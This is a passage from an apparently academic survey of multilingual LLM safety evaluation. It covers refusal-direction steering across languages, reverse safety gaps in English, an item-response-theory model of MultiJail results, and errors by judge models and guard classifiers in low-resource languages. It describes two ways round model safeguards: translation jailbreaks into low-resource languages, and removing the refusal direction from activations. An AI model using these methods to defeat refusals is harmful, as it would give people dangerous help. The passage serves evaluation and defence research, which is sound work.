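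Changing the activations directly gives stronger evidence. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, did this in 14 languages on several model families, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. They calculated a direction $r$ from the difference between harmful and harmless requests in one language. They then removed it from the activations while the model answered requests in another language, or added it with a strength $\alpha$:

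$$h'=h-(\hat r\cdot h)\,\hat r\qquad\text{or}\qquad h'=h+\alpha r$$

where $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length one. Removing the English direction made the models comply with far more harmful requests in the other languages. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well, with compliance near or above 90% in most cases. Adding a direction brought compliance close to zero in most languages. Refusal in these languages therefore depends on a shared direction, and this is a causal result.

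It doesn't explain why the direction responds less in some languages. Wang and colleagues suggest that models separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English. Their separation scores, where higher means clearer, only partly support this. Llama scored higher in English (0.50) than in Yoruba (0.32) or German (0.22), but it complied with 83% of the harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German.

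Yoruba was also their only language with very little training text. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the experiment in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik on Qwen2.5 14B. Adding the English direction cut compliance from 25% to 1% in Belarusian, but only from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. Directions calculated from Bashkir and Tajik requests had little or no effect on compliance in either language, perhaps because the model rarely refuses in them.

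The closest test of the weak-signal account is Aziz, Hanif and Koto's *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026). They calculated a single unit-length direction $v$ from ten high-resource languages and applied it to 23 languages on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. A request's score is $s=h\cdot v$. In the low-resource languages, the scores still separated harmful from harmless requests much better than chance, but harmful requests scored lower than in high-resource languages.

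Adding $\lambda v$ to the activation raises the score by exactly $\lambda$:

$$(h+\lambda v)\cdot v=s+\lambda$$

On Qwen, Aziz and colleagues found that a large enough $\lambda$ restored refusal and that languages with lower scores needed a larger one, although some requests still got an answer. Both findings are what we should see if the only problem is that scores fall short of a threshold.

This alone does not prove the account, because adding enough of the direction can make a model refuse harmless requests too. The team therefore tuned a small classifier on 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each target language, then added the direction when the classifier marked a request as harmful and removed it otherwise. In the six low-resource languages, the refusal rate for harmful requests was about 34 points higher than for harmless ones without this method and 54.5 points higher with it.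 The activations must therefore contain usable information about harm that the models do not fully act on.

For Amharic, however, this result conflicts with that of Oppong and colleagues, who measured a retained signal of −7% on Llama. This means that harmful Amharic requests scored slightly lower than safe ones along the English direction. The teams used different requests and read Llama at different layers, Aziz and colleagues at layer 10 and Oppong and colleagues at layer 16. The layer can make a large difference. Ivanova found that the Bashkir signal matched the English direction best at layers 35 to 40, but the experiment had measured it at layer 30.

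When a request is written in a different script, refusal may fail at an earlier stage of the model's processing. Bin Safi removed the Arabic refusal direction while three Gemma models answered Arabic requests written in Latin letters. This eliminated between 45% and 100% of the refusals that remained after the change of script, while removing a random direction eliminated none. At least in these models, those few refusals therefore use the normal mechanism.

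Bin Safi also had five models write each request back in its usual script and then answer their own version, without changing the models' activations. Refusals rose in 11 of 15 combinations of model and rewriting, and Gemma 3 4B's refusal rate for Hindi requests in Latin letters rose from 34% to 86%. The increase tended to be larger where the model had decoded the request more accurately. The models could often recover the meaning when asked, but did not do so reliably on their own, so training them to refuse in more scripts might not fix the problem.

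## Models that are less safe in English: separating model, request and language

A language gap may arise because the model refuses less readily in one language, because that language is hard for every model, or because translation changed the meaning of some requests. In May 2026, four researchers at Stanford University published a method for estimating these influences separately. They tested 16 models on the 315 MultiJail requests in all ten of its languages. They ran most models at four settings, with temperatures from 0.4 to 1.3, and counted each combination of model and settings as a separate configuration, which gave 61 configurations. They collected ten answers per request in each language from each configuration, or about 1.9 million answers in total.

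The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI (the developer of Grok) and the Chinese company DeepSeek. The team classes all five families as closed, and left out open models such as Llama and Qwen to save money. DeepSeek is a borderline case, because *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) counts DeepSeek V3.2 as open. The method is still relevant to open models, because their reported gaps mix the same influences. For example, Llama 3.1 8B gives harmful answers to 54% of requests in Bengali, but that rate alone can't show how much is due to the model, the language or the translations.

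GPT-5.2 scored each answer from 1 (step-by-step harmful help) to 5 (a clear refusal), with 0 for invalid answers. The team then reduced the scores to safe or unsafe. Most answers scored 1 or 5, so the cut-off between safe and unsafe makes little difference. Two people checked 300 answers, 30 per language. Their average agreement with GPT-5.2 (Cohen's kappa) was 0.87 overall, ranging from 0.73 in Bengali and Chinese to 1 in Arabic, Korean and Swahili.

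### Configurations that fail most in English

English had the highest ASR of the ten languages in 22 of the 61 configurations. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek configurations and only two of the other 41.

The count overstates the number of separate cases, because the 16 Grok configurations are four models at four settings each and the four DeepSeek configurations are a single model. Changing the settings never moved a model's overall ASR by more than 2.5 points. When the team repeated the analysis with one configuration per model, English was the least safe language for 6 of 16 models.

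Grok's reverse gap is large. The table pools answers from Grok's 16 configurations, with 50,400 answers per language. Both ASR columns exclude invalid answers. The last column also excludes answers that the service blocked or that showed the model had not understood the language.

| Language | ASR (%) | Answers showing incomprehension (%) | Corrected ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.0 | 0.6 | 22.3 |
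| Javanese | 15.4 | 4.0 | 16.1 |
| Swahili | 14.7 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| Bengali | 12.3 | 0.7 | 12.5 |

Most of the gap comes from the Grok versions that answer without reasoning first. Their attack success rate (ASR) was about 35% in English and 19% in Bengali, compared with 10% and 7% for the versions that reason. The worst configuration reached 38.5% in English. DeepSeek was much safer. Its ASR was about 3% across all ten languages at the only setting with a reported figure, so its reverse gap is probably only a few points.

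### Misunderstanding and English-written requests

A low ASR in Javanese could mean that the model did not understand Javanese. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) gives this explanation for low ASRs in several low-resource languages where models also rarely refused.

The Stanford team checked for misunderstandings by using GPT-4.1 mini to find Grok answers that contained a claim of being unable to read the language, a request for a translation or text unrelated to the request. These made up 2.2% of answers across the three low-resource languages, and removing them raised each language's rate by less than one percentage point. About 31% of the Javanese answers would have to be misunderstandings for Javanese to match English, but the check found 4%.

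However, the check counts any answer that engages with the content as genuine, so it would miss a model that misreads the one harmful word in a request and gives harmless advice on the same topic. It also covers only Grok.

The reverse gap could also come from the requests themselves. Deng and colleagues took most of MultiJail from English conversations in which people had tried to provoke a model, and wording chosen to work in English may work less well in translation. The Stanford team gives two arguments against this explanation. All the models received the same translations, so the translations alone can't explain why Grok fails most in English and most other models do not. The reversal also appeared on XSafety, a benchmark built differently.

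The XSafety result is better evidence than the team suggests. The team describes XSafety as written in English and translated with Google Translate, but 13 of its 14 parts come from a Chinese dataset, according to *All Languages Matter*, which introduced the benchmark. For most of XSafety, the English version is itself a translation, so English authorship can't explain a reverse gap there. Professional translators also corrected the machine translations in two rounds, changing 15.5% of the items in the first and 3.4% in the second. But XSafety includes neither Swahili nor Javanese, so it provides less evidence about low-resource languages.

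### Reverse gaps in other tests

Other tests also find models that are less safe in English, though not always the same ones. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) scored 14 models from 0 to 1 for safety on 670 requests, each in English and three other languages. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.49 in English and 0.52 over all four languages, and DeepSeek R1 scored 0.45 and 0.48. Since English makes up a quarter of the combined sample, the difference between English and the other three languages is about 0.04 for both models. Grok 4.3, which is newer than the models the Stanford team tested, scored 0.72 on both measures, and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.64 on both. Seven models were less safe outside English, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest drop, from 0.65 to 0.53.

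Anthropic's models also sometimes do worse in English. In the HarmBench test by Atil and colleagues, English tied for Claude Sonnet 4's highest attack success rate. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (Said and Sani, 2025) tested three models on requests about crimes common in Nigeria, in English and in Hausa versions written by native speakers. Claude Opus 4.5 gave safe answers to 37% of the requests in English and 45% in Hausa, while GPT-5.1 did so for 45% in English and 31% in Hausa. Gemini 3 Pro was 2.5 percentage points safer in Hausa, a difference of only 6 requests out of 240. Because the 240 requests were 60 basic requests in four wordings each, even the difference for Claude is uncertain.

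Lee and colleagues compared English with Korean on 1,235 requests about threats such as terrorism and organised crime. On direct requests, five closed models complied more often in English, by 4.5 points on average, while five open models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3, complied more often in Korean, by 6 points. DeepSeek was less safe in English on MultiJail but less safe in Korean here, so the direction of the gap can depend on the requests as well as the model.

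When the same requests carried jailbreaks, nearly all the models gave less harmful answers in Korean than in English, and the average harm score was about 10 points lower on a 100-point scale. Lee and colleagues suggest that people had refined the jailbreaks in English against American models, and that translation spoiled details that made them work. This would explain why the open models' advantage in Korean disappeared on direct requests. Many models also refused more harmless requests in Korean, in some cases about twice as many, so part of the apparent safety was over-refusal.

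In a separate test, Lee and colleagues reran MultiJail on 13 models. The average ASR was 24.5% in the low-resource languages and 22.2% in the high-resource ones (including English). The low-resource rate was lower for seven models, though never by more than 1.5 points. The models with the largest gaps in the opposite direction were open ones: Llama 3.1 8B (17.4 points), EXAONE 3.5 7.8B (9.4) and Mistral Large 3 (8.8). Because English is only one of four languages in the high-resource group, these figures can't show whether English was the least safe. The reported significance tests are also doubtful. The p-value for the overall difference of 2.3 points is 0.24, but with roughly 25,000 and 33,000 answers in the two groups, a standard test would find that difference highly significant.

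### Item response theory

Psychologists developed item response theory to analyse exams. If two pupils take different exams and both score 70%, the one with the harder questions has done better. The theory gives each pupil an ability and each question a difficulty, on the same scale, and assumes that the chance of a right answer depends on the difference between them. A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the recorded answers.

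In the Stanford version, each model configuration is a pupil, each request is a question, and a safe answer is a right answer. The team adds terms for language. The probability that configuration $j$ answers request $i$ safely in language $\ell$ is

$$P(\text{safe})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_i s}},\qquad s=\theta_j+\delta_{j\ell}-\beta_i-\gamma_\ell-\tau_{i\ell}$$

where $s$ is a net score. The terms are:

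| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| $\theta_j$ | Model robustness | How readily the configuration gives safe answers |
| $\delta_{j\ell}$ | Model-by-language adjustment | How much better or worse this configuration does in this language than the other terms predict |
| $\beta_i$ | Request hardness | How hard it is to answer this request safely |
| $\gamma_\ell$ | Language difficulty | How much harder safe answers are in this language, for all models and requests |
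| $\tau_{i\ell}$ | Request-by-language gap | Extra difficulty of this request in this language |
| $\alpha_i$ | Discrimination | How sharply this request separates robust models from weak ones |

In English, $\delta$, $\gamma$ and $\tau$ are all zero, so the other languages are measured against it.

Suppose a configuration has a robustness of 1.5, a request has a hardness of −0.5 and the discrimination is 1. In English, the net score is 2 and the chance of a safe answer is $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 88%. In a language with a difficulty of 1 and no other adjustments, the net score falls to 1 and the chance to 73%. If the request also has a gap of 2 in that language, the net score falls to −1 and the chance to 27%.

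The same difficulty has a much smaller effect on a very robust model. If its net score falls from 5 to 4, its chance of a safe answer falls only from 99.3% to 98.2%. One unit of language difficulty adds 15 points to the first model's ASR and about 1 point to the second's. Two models can therefore show very different language gaps in percentage points even if the language is equally hard for both.

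The formula also gives a condition for a reverse gap. For a request with no gap of its own, the net score in another language minus the net score in English is

$$\delta_{j\ell}-\gamma_\ell$$

A model is less safe in English than in another language when attacks on it succeed more often in English. Either models in general are safer in the other language than in English, or this model is unusually safe in that language.

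Measuring robustness with one number assumes that a model good at refusing one kind of harmful request is usually good at refusing others. The team tested this across 18 categories, from weapons to harassment, and found that a single underlying factor accounted for most of the pattern. But some categories were harder for some models than for others.

### Anchor requests

The answers alone can't separate language difficulty from the request-by-language gaps, because only their sum affects the prediction. For any number $c$,

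$$\gamma_\ell+\tau_{i\ell}=(\gamma_\ell+c)+(\tau_{i\ell}-c)$$

A language with a difficulty of 1 and no gaps would produce the same answers as a language with no difficulty and a gap of 1 on every request. The team therefore chose 40 anchor requests and assumed their gaps were close to zero in every language. These anchors determine each language's difficulty, which in turn determines the gaps for the other 275 requests.

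The standard procedure for choosing anchors rejected every request, because each one behaved differently in at least one language. The team instead used the requests that differed least. A separate check still flagged each anchor in an average of 3 of the 9 other languages, compared with 5.6 for the requests not chosen.

The team tested its selection method on simulated answers with known gaps. When half the requests had gaps, split evenly between positive and negative, 4% of the chosen anchors were faulty. When all the gaps went in the same direction, 60% were faulty, which is worse than choosing at random. With a mix like the one in the real data, 27% were faulty, but that mix was estimated using the original anchors.

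The reverse gap does not depend on the anchors, since it also appears in the raw rates. It barely changed when the team replaced English as the reference language, and English remained the least safe language for 19 to 22 configurations. The list of requests with the largest gaps was less stable: on average, about 55 of the top 100 combinations of request and language stayed the same from one reference language to another.

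Shared difficulty was often lower outside English. In seven of the nine languages, only 17% to 27% of the 275 requests were harder than in English. The share was 34% in Swahili and 44% in Javanese. This comparison leaves out the models' own adjustments, which averaged −0.26 and so made their answers somewhat less safe outside English.

### Flaws in MultiJail

Translation quality explains very little of the request-by-language gaps. The team rated all the translations with automatic measures and had native speakers rate the 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali. On the automatic measures, better translations tended to have slightly smaller gaps, with a correlation of about −0.10, so quality accounts for about 1% of the variation. With the native speakers' ratings, the correlation was practically zero.

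This does not rule out a more general effect of translation. If all the translations into a language made the requests a little milder, the estimated language difficulty would be lower, because $\tau$ captures only differences between requests.

A few severe mistranslations produced very large gaps. The team found six among the 50 largest gaps, when chance would predict about two. In one, a slang term for stealing a car became a request to warm the car up in Bengali. In another, a question about drugging someone's drink became a question about stealing the drink in Chinese. The models were more willing to answer the altered requests, which made them look less safe in those languages. Correcting these errors would make the reverse gap slightly larger.

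The request about car theft is difficult to translate into most languages. It accounts for seven of the 15 largest gaps, including the largest, 8.6 in Swahili. It also distorts the evidence for the team's conclusion that gaps are larger for physical crimes such as theft than for abstract harms such as discrimination. Among the 100 largest gaps, those for theft average 4.0 and those for discrimination 2.2. Without the seven gaps from this request, the theft average drops to 2.1 and no longer supports the conclusion. Weapons still average 2.7, so there may be some difference between physical and abstract harms.

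Native speakers rated 40 of the 945 translations as poor or unintelligible and another 66 as having noticeable problems. This combined share of 11% is surprising because native speakers had already translated and checked the dataset, with a target pass rate above 97%. However, the two checks used different scales, so a translation with awkward grammar might have passed the original one.

Good translations can also change how serious a request seems. The team examined 30 translations with a perfect rating and a very large gap, and native speakers saw a cultural difference in 12. Some referred to American institutions, such as the social security number, that mean little elsewhere. In five, the harmful purpose was less obvious in the other culture. The team chose these 30 examples for their large gaps, so they can't show how common this is.

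GPT-5.2 rated how harmful each of MultiJail's 315 English requests looked from its wording and classed 45 (14%) as mostly or entirely harmless. One was about how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card. Refusing such a request counts as safe, so a model that refuses too much gets a lower ASR. The ratings had no significant relationship with the gaps between languages, so these requests mainly affect the overall rates.

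Judging errors could also explain some of the largest gaps. Three models judged the same answers, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed less on the 100 request-language pairs with the largest gaps (kappa 0.45) than on the rest (0.76). Across all the requests, though, gap size was only weakly related to disagreement among the judges.

### Answers that change from one sample to the next

Ten answers per request show something that a single answer can't. A model that gives ten safe answers has a firm refusal, while one that gives five safe and five unsafe answers is close to the boundary between refusing and complying. The team measured this uncertainty with entropy:

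$$H=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the share of safe answers. Entropy is 0 when all ten answers agree, 0.47 when one differs and 1 when they split evenly. Bengali, Swahili and Javanese had both the highest average entropy and the largest share of requests with mixed answers.

Two languages can therefore have the same ASR but carry different risks. Suppose the ASR is 10% in both. In one language, the model always answers the same 10% of requests harmfully. In the other, it has a 10% chance of answering any request harmfully each time it is asked. Someone who makes each request ten times would get a harmful answer to 10% of the requests in the first language and about 65% in the second.

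Tests at temperature 0 don't show this difference. Aziz and colleagues, for instance, ran MultiJail this way, with one answer per request. A request just on the safe side of the boundary then looks the same as one the model would refuse every time.

A model's overall ASR changed by only 0.3 to 2.5 points between settings, but the safety of individual answers varied much more. Agreement on whether each answer was safe was only moderate to good, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two sets of labels) from 0.48 to 0.76. A study that reports only rates per language therefore loses little by using one setting, but a list of the requests a model fails on could change considerably with the setting.

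### Predicting answers left out of the data

If the terms describe something real, they should predict answers that the team did not use to estimate them. The team tested this by leaving out a random fifth of the data, then each language in turn, then each model family. It used AUC to measure how well the predictions separated safe answers from unsafe ones.

| Left out | AUC with item response theory | Best simple method | AUC with that method |
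|---|---|---|---|
| Random fifth of the data | 0.94 | Average for the same request and language | 0.89 |
| One language | 0.88 | The model's average in the other languages | 0.70 |
| One model family | 0.83 | Average for the same request and language | 0.86 |

With a random fifth of the data held out, the request-by-language gaps contributed about 0.05 of the AUC. They added nothing for a new language, because there were no answers in that language to estimate its gaps from.

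The comparison for a new language is too favourable to item response theory because none of the simple methods used the obvious way to guess how a model will answer a request in Swahili, which is to look at how models answered it in the other nine languages. The result still shows that a request's hardness largely carries over between languages.

The method is weak on new model families because, without any answers from a family, it can't estimate that family's robustness or its adjustments for each language. The simple average needs neither estimate, and it predicted slightly better. Llama and Qwen would both be new families, so researchers can't use values estimated from closed models to judge how safe an open model is in Bengali or Swahili. They would have to collect answers from the open models and estimate the terms again. They would also need a stricter check for misunderstanding, because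 invalid answers made up only 0.7% of the Stanford data but more than a third of Llama 2 7B's MultiJail answers in Bengali and Swahili.

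## Low-resource-language attacks scored by three judges

Judges can disagree sharply on invalid answers, which are common in languages a model handles poorly. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, October 2026) compared three judges on eight jailbreaks against Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B, using 50 AdvBench requests chosen to avoid near-repeats. One of the jailbreaks was the translation attack from the 2023 Brown study. Nguyen's team machine-translated each request into Scottish Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani and counted the best of the four results. The table gives the ASR in percent, with plain English requests for comparison.

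| Model | Requests | Keyword matching | Fine-tuned classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | English | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 2 7B | Low-resource, best of four | 92 | 50 | 2 |
| Vicuna 7B | English | 30 | 4 | 24 |
| Vicuna 7B | Low-resource, best of four | 100 | 80 | 6 |
| Qwen3 8B | English | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3 8B | Low-resource, best of four | 96 | 58 | 0 |

Averaged over the three models, translation was the most successful of the eight attacks according to the first two judges (96% and 63%) and the least successful according to the third (3%). For Vicuna, the success rate was 70 points higher for translated requests than for English ones with keyword matching, but 18 points lower with the Qwen3 judge. English requests had only one attempt each, while translated requests had more, so limiting the translated requests to one attempt could not shrink the 18-point gap.

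### How each judge works

Keyword matching, the original AdvBench measure, counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. The team first translated the answers back into English, so a refusal could also be counted as a success if the translation worded it unusually.

Huang and others trained the fine-tuned classifier in 2023 on pairs of answers, using people's judgements of which was more helpful and harmless. It gives each answer a risk score, and a score above 0.5 counts as a successful attack.

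The third judge is Qwen3-30B, a general-purpose language model that applies StrongREJECT's written instructions and scoring formula. A score above 0.5 counts as a success. Under these instructions, an answer is a refusal if it has no relevant content or no specific information that would help, so an irrelevant answer scores zero but counts as a success under keyword matching. The exact threshold hardly matters because the average scores for the translated requests were between 0.005 and 0.035, so low that counting every score above zero would raise successes from 4 in 150 to at most 10.

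Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 Vicuna answers that went to the fine-tuned classifier and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The classifier counted 40 of the 50 as successes, so at least 21 of those successes were only translations. It may have reacted to the harmful words in them. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, Huang and others had earlier found that the classifier also flagged answers consisting only of special markers, such as the one for an unknown word.

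The classifier can also be stricter than the Qwen3 judge about what counts as a successful attack. On a jailbreak that wraps the request in a science-fiction story, the classifier counted no attempts as successful, while the Qwen3 judge counted 37%.

No one labelled the translated answers by hand, so their true success rate is unknown. In the nearest check, which was in English, the team sent Llama 2 each plain request 100 times and counted a request as successful if at least one answer was judged successful. The success rate was 100% with keyword matching, 80% with the classifier and 50% with the Qwen3 judge. An informal reading by one team member gave about 42%, so the Qwen3 judge was the closest to a human reading in English.

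Its low rates for the translated requests are plausible for small models that hardly know the four languages. They do not contradict the 79% attack success rate that the Brown team reported for GPT-4. GPT-4 is a much stronger model, and the people who labelled its answers did not count mere translations as successes.

### Whether the judges scored the same answers

The paper states that all three judges used the same set of answers, but also that the thesis it is based on does not fully specify which answers each judge received. Even if the set was the same, the judges used it differently. Keyword matching counted an attack as successful if any of the four answers to a request lacked a refusal phrase. The classifier judged only one answer, which a separate scoring model had picked. The Qwen3 judge scored all four and kept the highest score.

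Taking the best of four answers inflates the keyword rate. If each answer independently had a 55% chance of containing no refusal phrase, 96% of requests would count as successful attacks. Some of the difference between keyword matching and the classifier may come from this selection. But the Qwen3 judge also had four chances per request, so selection can't explain why its rates are so low.

### How judge errors create a language gap

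Two numbers describe a judge's errors. Sensitivity, $t$, is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and the false-alarm rate, $f$, is the share of other answers that it wrongly counts as successes. If the true rate is $\alpha$, the judge correctly flags a share $t$ of the successes and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the remaining $1-\alpha$. Adding the two gives

$$\text{observed rate}=t\alpha+f(1-\alpha)$$

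Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of requests in both English and Swahili. In 1,000 answers per language, 100 are harmful and 900 are not. In English, the judge has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, so it flags 95 harmful answers and 9 others, for a measured rate of 10.4%. In Swahili, its sensitivity is 70% and its false-alarm rate is 12%, so it flags 70 harmful answers and 108 others, for a measured rate of 17.8%. The 7.4-point gap comes entirely from the judge's errors.

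The Swahili judge misses nearly a third of the harmful answers but still overestimates the attack success rate, because harmless answers are nine times as common and it labels some of them harmful. The overestimate grows when an attack counts as successful if any of several answers is judged harmful. With a false-alarm rate of 12% and four independent answers per request, the measured rate would be 40% even if every answer were harmless.

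If the judge makes the same errors in both languages, the observed gap is

$$(t-f)(\alpha_1-\alpha_2)$$

A judge with the Swahili error rates in both languages would measure a true gap of 20 points as 11.6. As long as the judge's sensitivity is higher than its false-alarm rate, only error rates that differ between languages can create or reverse a gap.

Overall accuracy doesn't reveal such differences. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. But its sensitivity and false-alarm rate are 76% and 16% for the first model and 90% and 30% for the second, so it reports attack success rates of 46% and 60%. The same could happen with two languages.

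Researchers who know both error rates can recover the true rate:

$$\alpha=\frac{\text{observed rate}-f}{t-f}$$

In the Swahili case, this gives $(17.8-12)/(70-12)$, or 10%. But estimating the judge's error rates requires human labels in each language, and small samples are not enough. If 10 of 100 hand-checked answers are harmful and the judge flags 7 of those 10, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from 40% to 89%.

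### Guard classifiers in many languages

Guard classifiers are models trained specifically to flag harmful requests and answers. Developers use them as filters, and researchers use them as cheap judges. *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduced a guard for 17 languages and a test set. The Qwen team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) compares several guards on the answers in that test set. The table gives their F1 scores for detecting harmful answers. F1 combines sensitivity with precision (the share of flagged answers that are harmful), and a perfect score is 100.

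| Guard | English | Chinese | Arabic | Korean | Eight less-tested languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 74.5 | 70.8 | 44.4 | 65.2 | 58.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 69.7 | 62.8 | 62.6 | 64.0 | 65.4 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 77.7 | 70.4 | 77.2 | 73.6 | 74.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 79.3 | 76.1 | 78.6 | 76.0 | 77.5 |

The two multilingual guards score only slightly lower outside English, whereas WildGuard's score falls by 30 points in Arabic. But the 17 languages in the test all have a fair amount of training text, and they don't include Bengali, Swahili, Telugu or any of the four languages in the translation attack. PolyGuard's training doesn't cover Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian or Latvian either, although Krasnodębska and colleagues used it as one of their judges in all four. Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages, but 94% of its training data is in 13 of them.

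Kumar and colleagues labelled English examples with the help of several models, then applied the same labels to the translations. Three people per language checked 50 items each. Their majority verdicts on the English text and its translation nearly always matched (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.94). But individual annotators agreed only moderately (0.46), so some of a guard's apparent errors may reflect disagreement over what is harmful.

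Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for cases where policies differ. On a test of harmful requests in 40 languages, the 8B version scores 92 in English if controversial requests count as unsafe and 75 if they count as safe. In the 30 less common languages, it scores 84 and 44. The guard evidently labels far more harmful requests controversial in those languages, so the choice of how to count them can itself produce a large gap between languages.

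An F1 score also can't show whether a guard would raise or lower an ASR, because it combines misses and false alarms into one number. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on another multilingual guard, reports them separately. The smaller HaloGuard misses little harmful text in any group of languages but flags much more harmless text in Indian and Southeast Asian languages. Used as a judge, it would tend to make models look less safe in those languages than they are.

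*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) tested PolyGuard and two sizes of Qwen3Guard on hateful remarks that contain no openly hateful words. In every language, each guard either flagged at least 20% of harmless remarks or missed at least 20% of hateful ones. That task is harder than spotting instructions for a crime, so the error rates do not apply directly to tests of attack success rates.

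### Agreement with people, language by language

General language models such as GPT-4o are now more common judges than guard models. For *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, one native speaker per language scored 400 answers on the same five-point scale as GPT-4o. The speaker and GPT-4o gave the same score in 85% of cases in English, 81% in Chinese and 78% in Hindi. A version of Cohen's kappa that gives credit for near misses was 0.72, 0.75 and 0.73. By that measure, GPT-4o agreed with the native speaker no less in Hindi than in English.

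Raw agreement is especially misleading when nearly all answers are safe, as *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) points out. If 95% of the answers in a language are safe, a judge that labels every answer safe agrees with people 95% of the time but misses every unsafe answer.

How often a judge agrees with people also depends on the task. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) had its judge choose between safe and unsafe, and reports a kappa with people of 0.84 in Bengali and 0.81 in Marathi. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a survey, describes a test of general answer quality in which a judge agreed very little with people in the same two languages. There is less evidence for less-resourced languages, and it is less encouraging. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), a study of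 requests for misinformation, three judges mostly matched people on more than 85% of answers but did noticeably worse in Igbo.

Two capable judges can also find different gaps between languages in the same answers. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) used GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 to label Llama 3 8B's answers to MultiJail. GPT-4o labeled 9 answers harmful in English and 34 in Korean, a gap of 8 percentage points. Claude labeled 8 and 49 harmful, a gap of 13 points. In Swahili, the judges found similar numbers of harmful answers (129 for GPT-4o and 133 for Claude) but different numbers of invalid ones (94 and 71), so their ASRs would differ more over valid answers than over all answers.

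### The joint test by AI safety institutes

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the broadest comparisons of a judge model with human annotators. Government institutes and other public bodies ran the exercise, led by Singapore with participants from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. They tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in ten languages on privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Annotators and a judge model, which the report does not name, marked each answer as acceptable or not and as a refusal or not.

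The judge differed from the annotators most often in Japanese (18.9%), followed by Telugu (15.0%), Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). In the other four languages, including English and Swahili, the rate was 5% or less. The judge agreed with the annotators more often in Swahili than in Japanese, even though Japanese has far more training text.

These percentages are only roughly comparable. Jailbreaks caused the most disagreement in every non-English language where the institutes tested them, but the Cantonese and Farsi tests included no jailbreaks. Most languages also had few annotators, so one strict annotator could raise a language's figure. In French, the judge agreed with people about acceptability 97% of the time, which suggests that the 8.3% includes disagreements about what counts as a refusal.

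The judge's most common error was accepting an answer because it began with a warning, even though the answer then gave the harmful information. In 21 cases, the English answer was acceptable and the Farsi answer was not. Most of these Farsi answers were safe overall but contained an unsafe detail that the judge overlooked, so judge errors can hide a real gap between the two languages as well as create a false one.

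The judge also missed Farsi refusals unless they came at the start of the answer. In Farsi, the explanation often comes before the refusal, possibly because a blunt refusal would be impolite. A list of refusal phrases translated from English would probably miss many of these refusals too.

### Whether to translate answers before judging

Deng, Ifebi and Nguyen and their colleagues all translated answers into English before judging them, but Atil and colleagues did not.

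Translation is most justified when the judge is weak outside English. WildGuard, which Ifebi and colleagues used, would have been a poor choice for untranslated Arabic. *Apertus* (2025), a report on a multilingual open model, describes a violent threat that OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag in Portuguese. The tool's violence score was 0.90 higher for the English translation.

Translating answers into English before judging them can add errors. It can soften a threat, lose a refusal or turn broken text into fluent English. Atil and colleagues chose to judge the original answers because of preliminary trials, but they give no figures for those trials.

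Judging a translation instead of the original answer changes many labels. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, GPT-4o's labels for original and translated answers in lower-resource languages agreed in 72% to 95% of cases, depending on the test. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) found closer agreement in high- and medium-resource languages, but its judge rated answers as more supportive of limiting rights when they were in English. If only the non-English answers were translated, a shift in one direction like this would look like a difference between languages.

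Results outside safety are just as mixed. In *Benchmarking and Boosting Multilingual Capabilities of LVLMs via OCR-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2025), translating answers about images lowered the average score across nine languages by 1.5 to 3 points out of 100, though scores in some languages could have changed more. In *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026), judges comparing the quality of two answers changed 11% to 14% of their verdicts between English and Chinese. A judge that scores untranslated answers therefore won't necessarily apply the same standard in every language.

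Agreement between the two methods doesn't show that either is right, since both may misjudge the same answers. To compare their accuracy, researchers would need native speakers of each language to label the same answers that the judge scores with both methods. Until such tests are published, translation is the safer choice for judges trained mainly on English, while neither method has clear support for strong multilingual judges.

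### Two conditions for comparing languages

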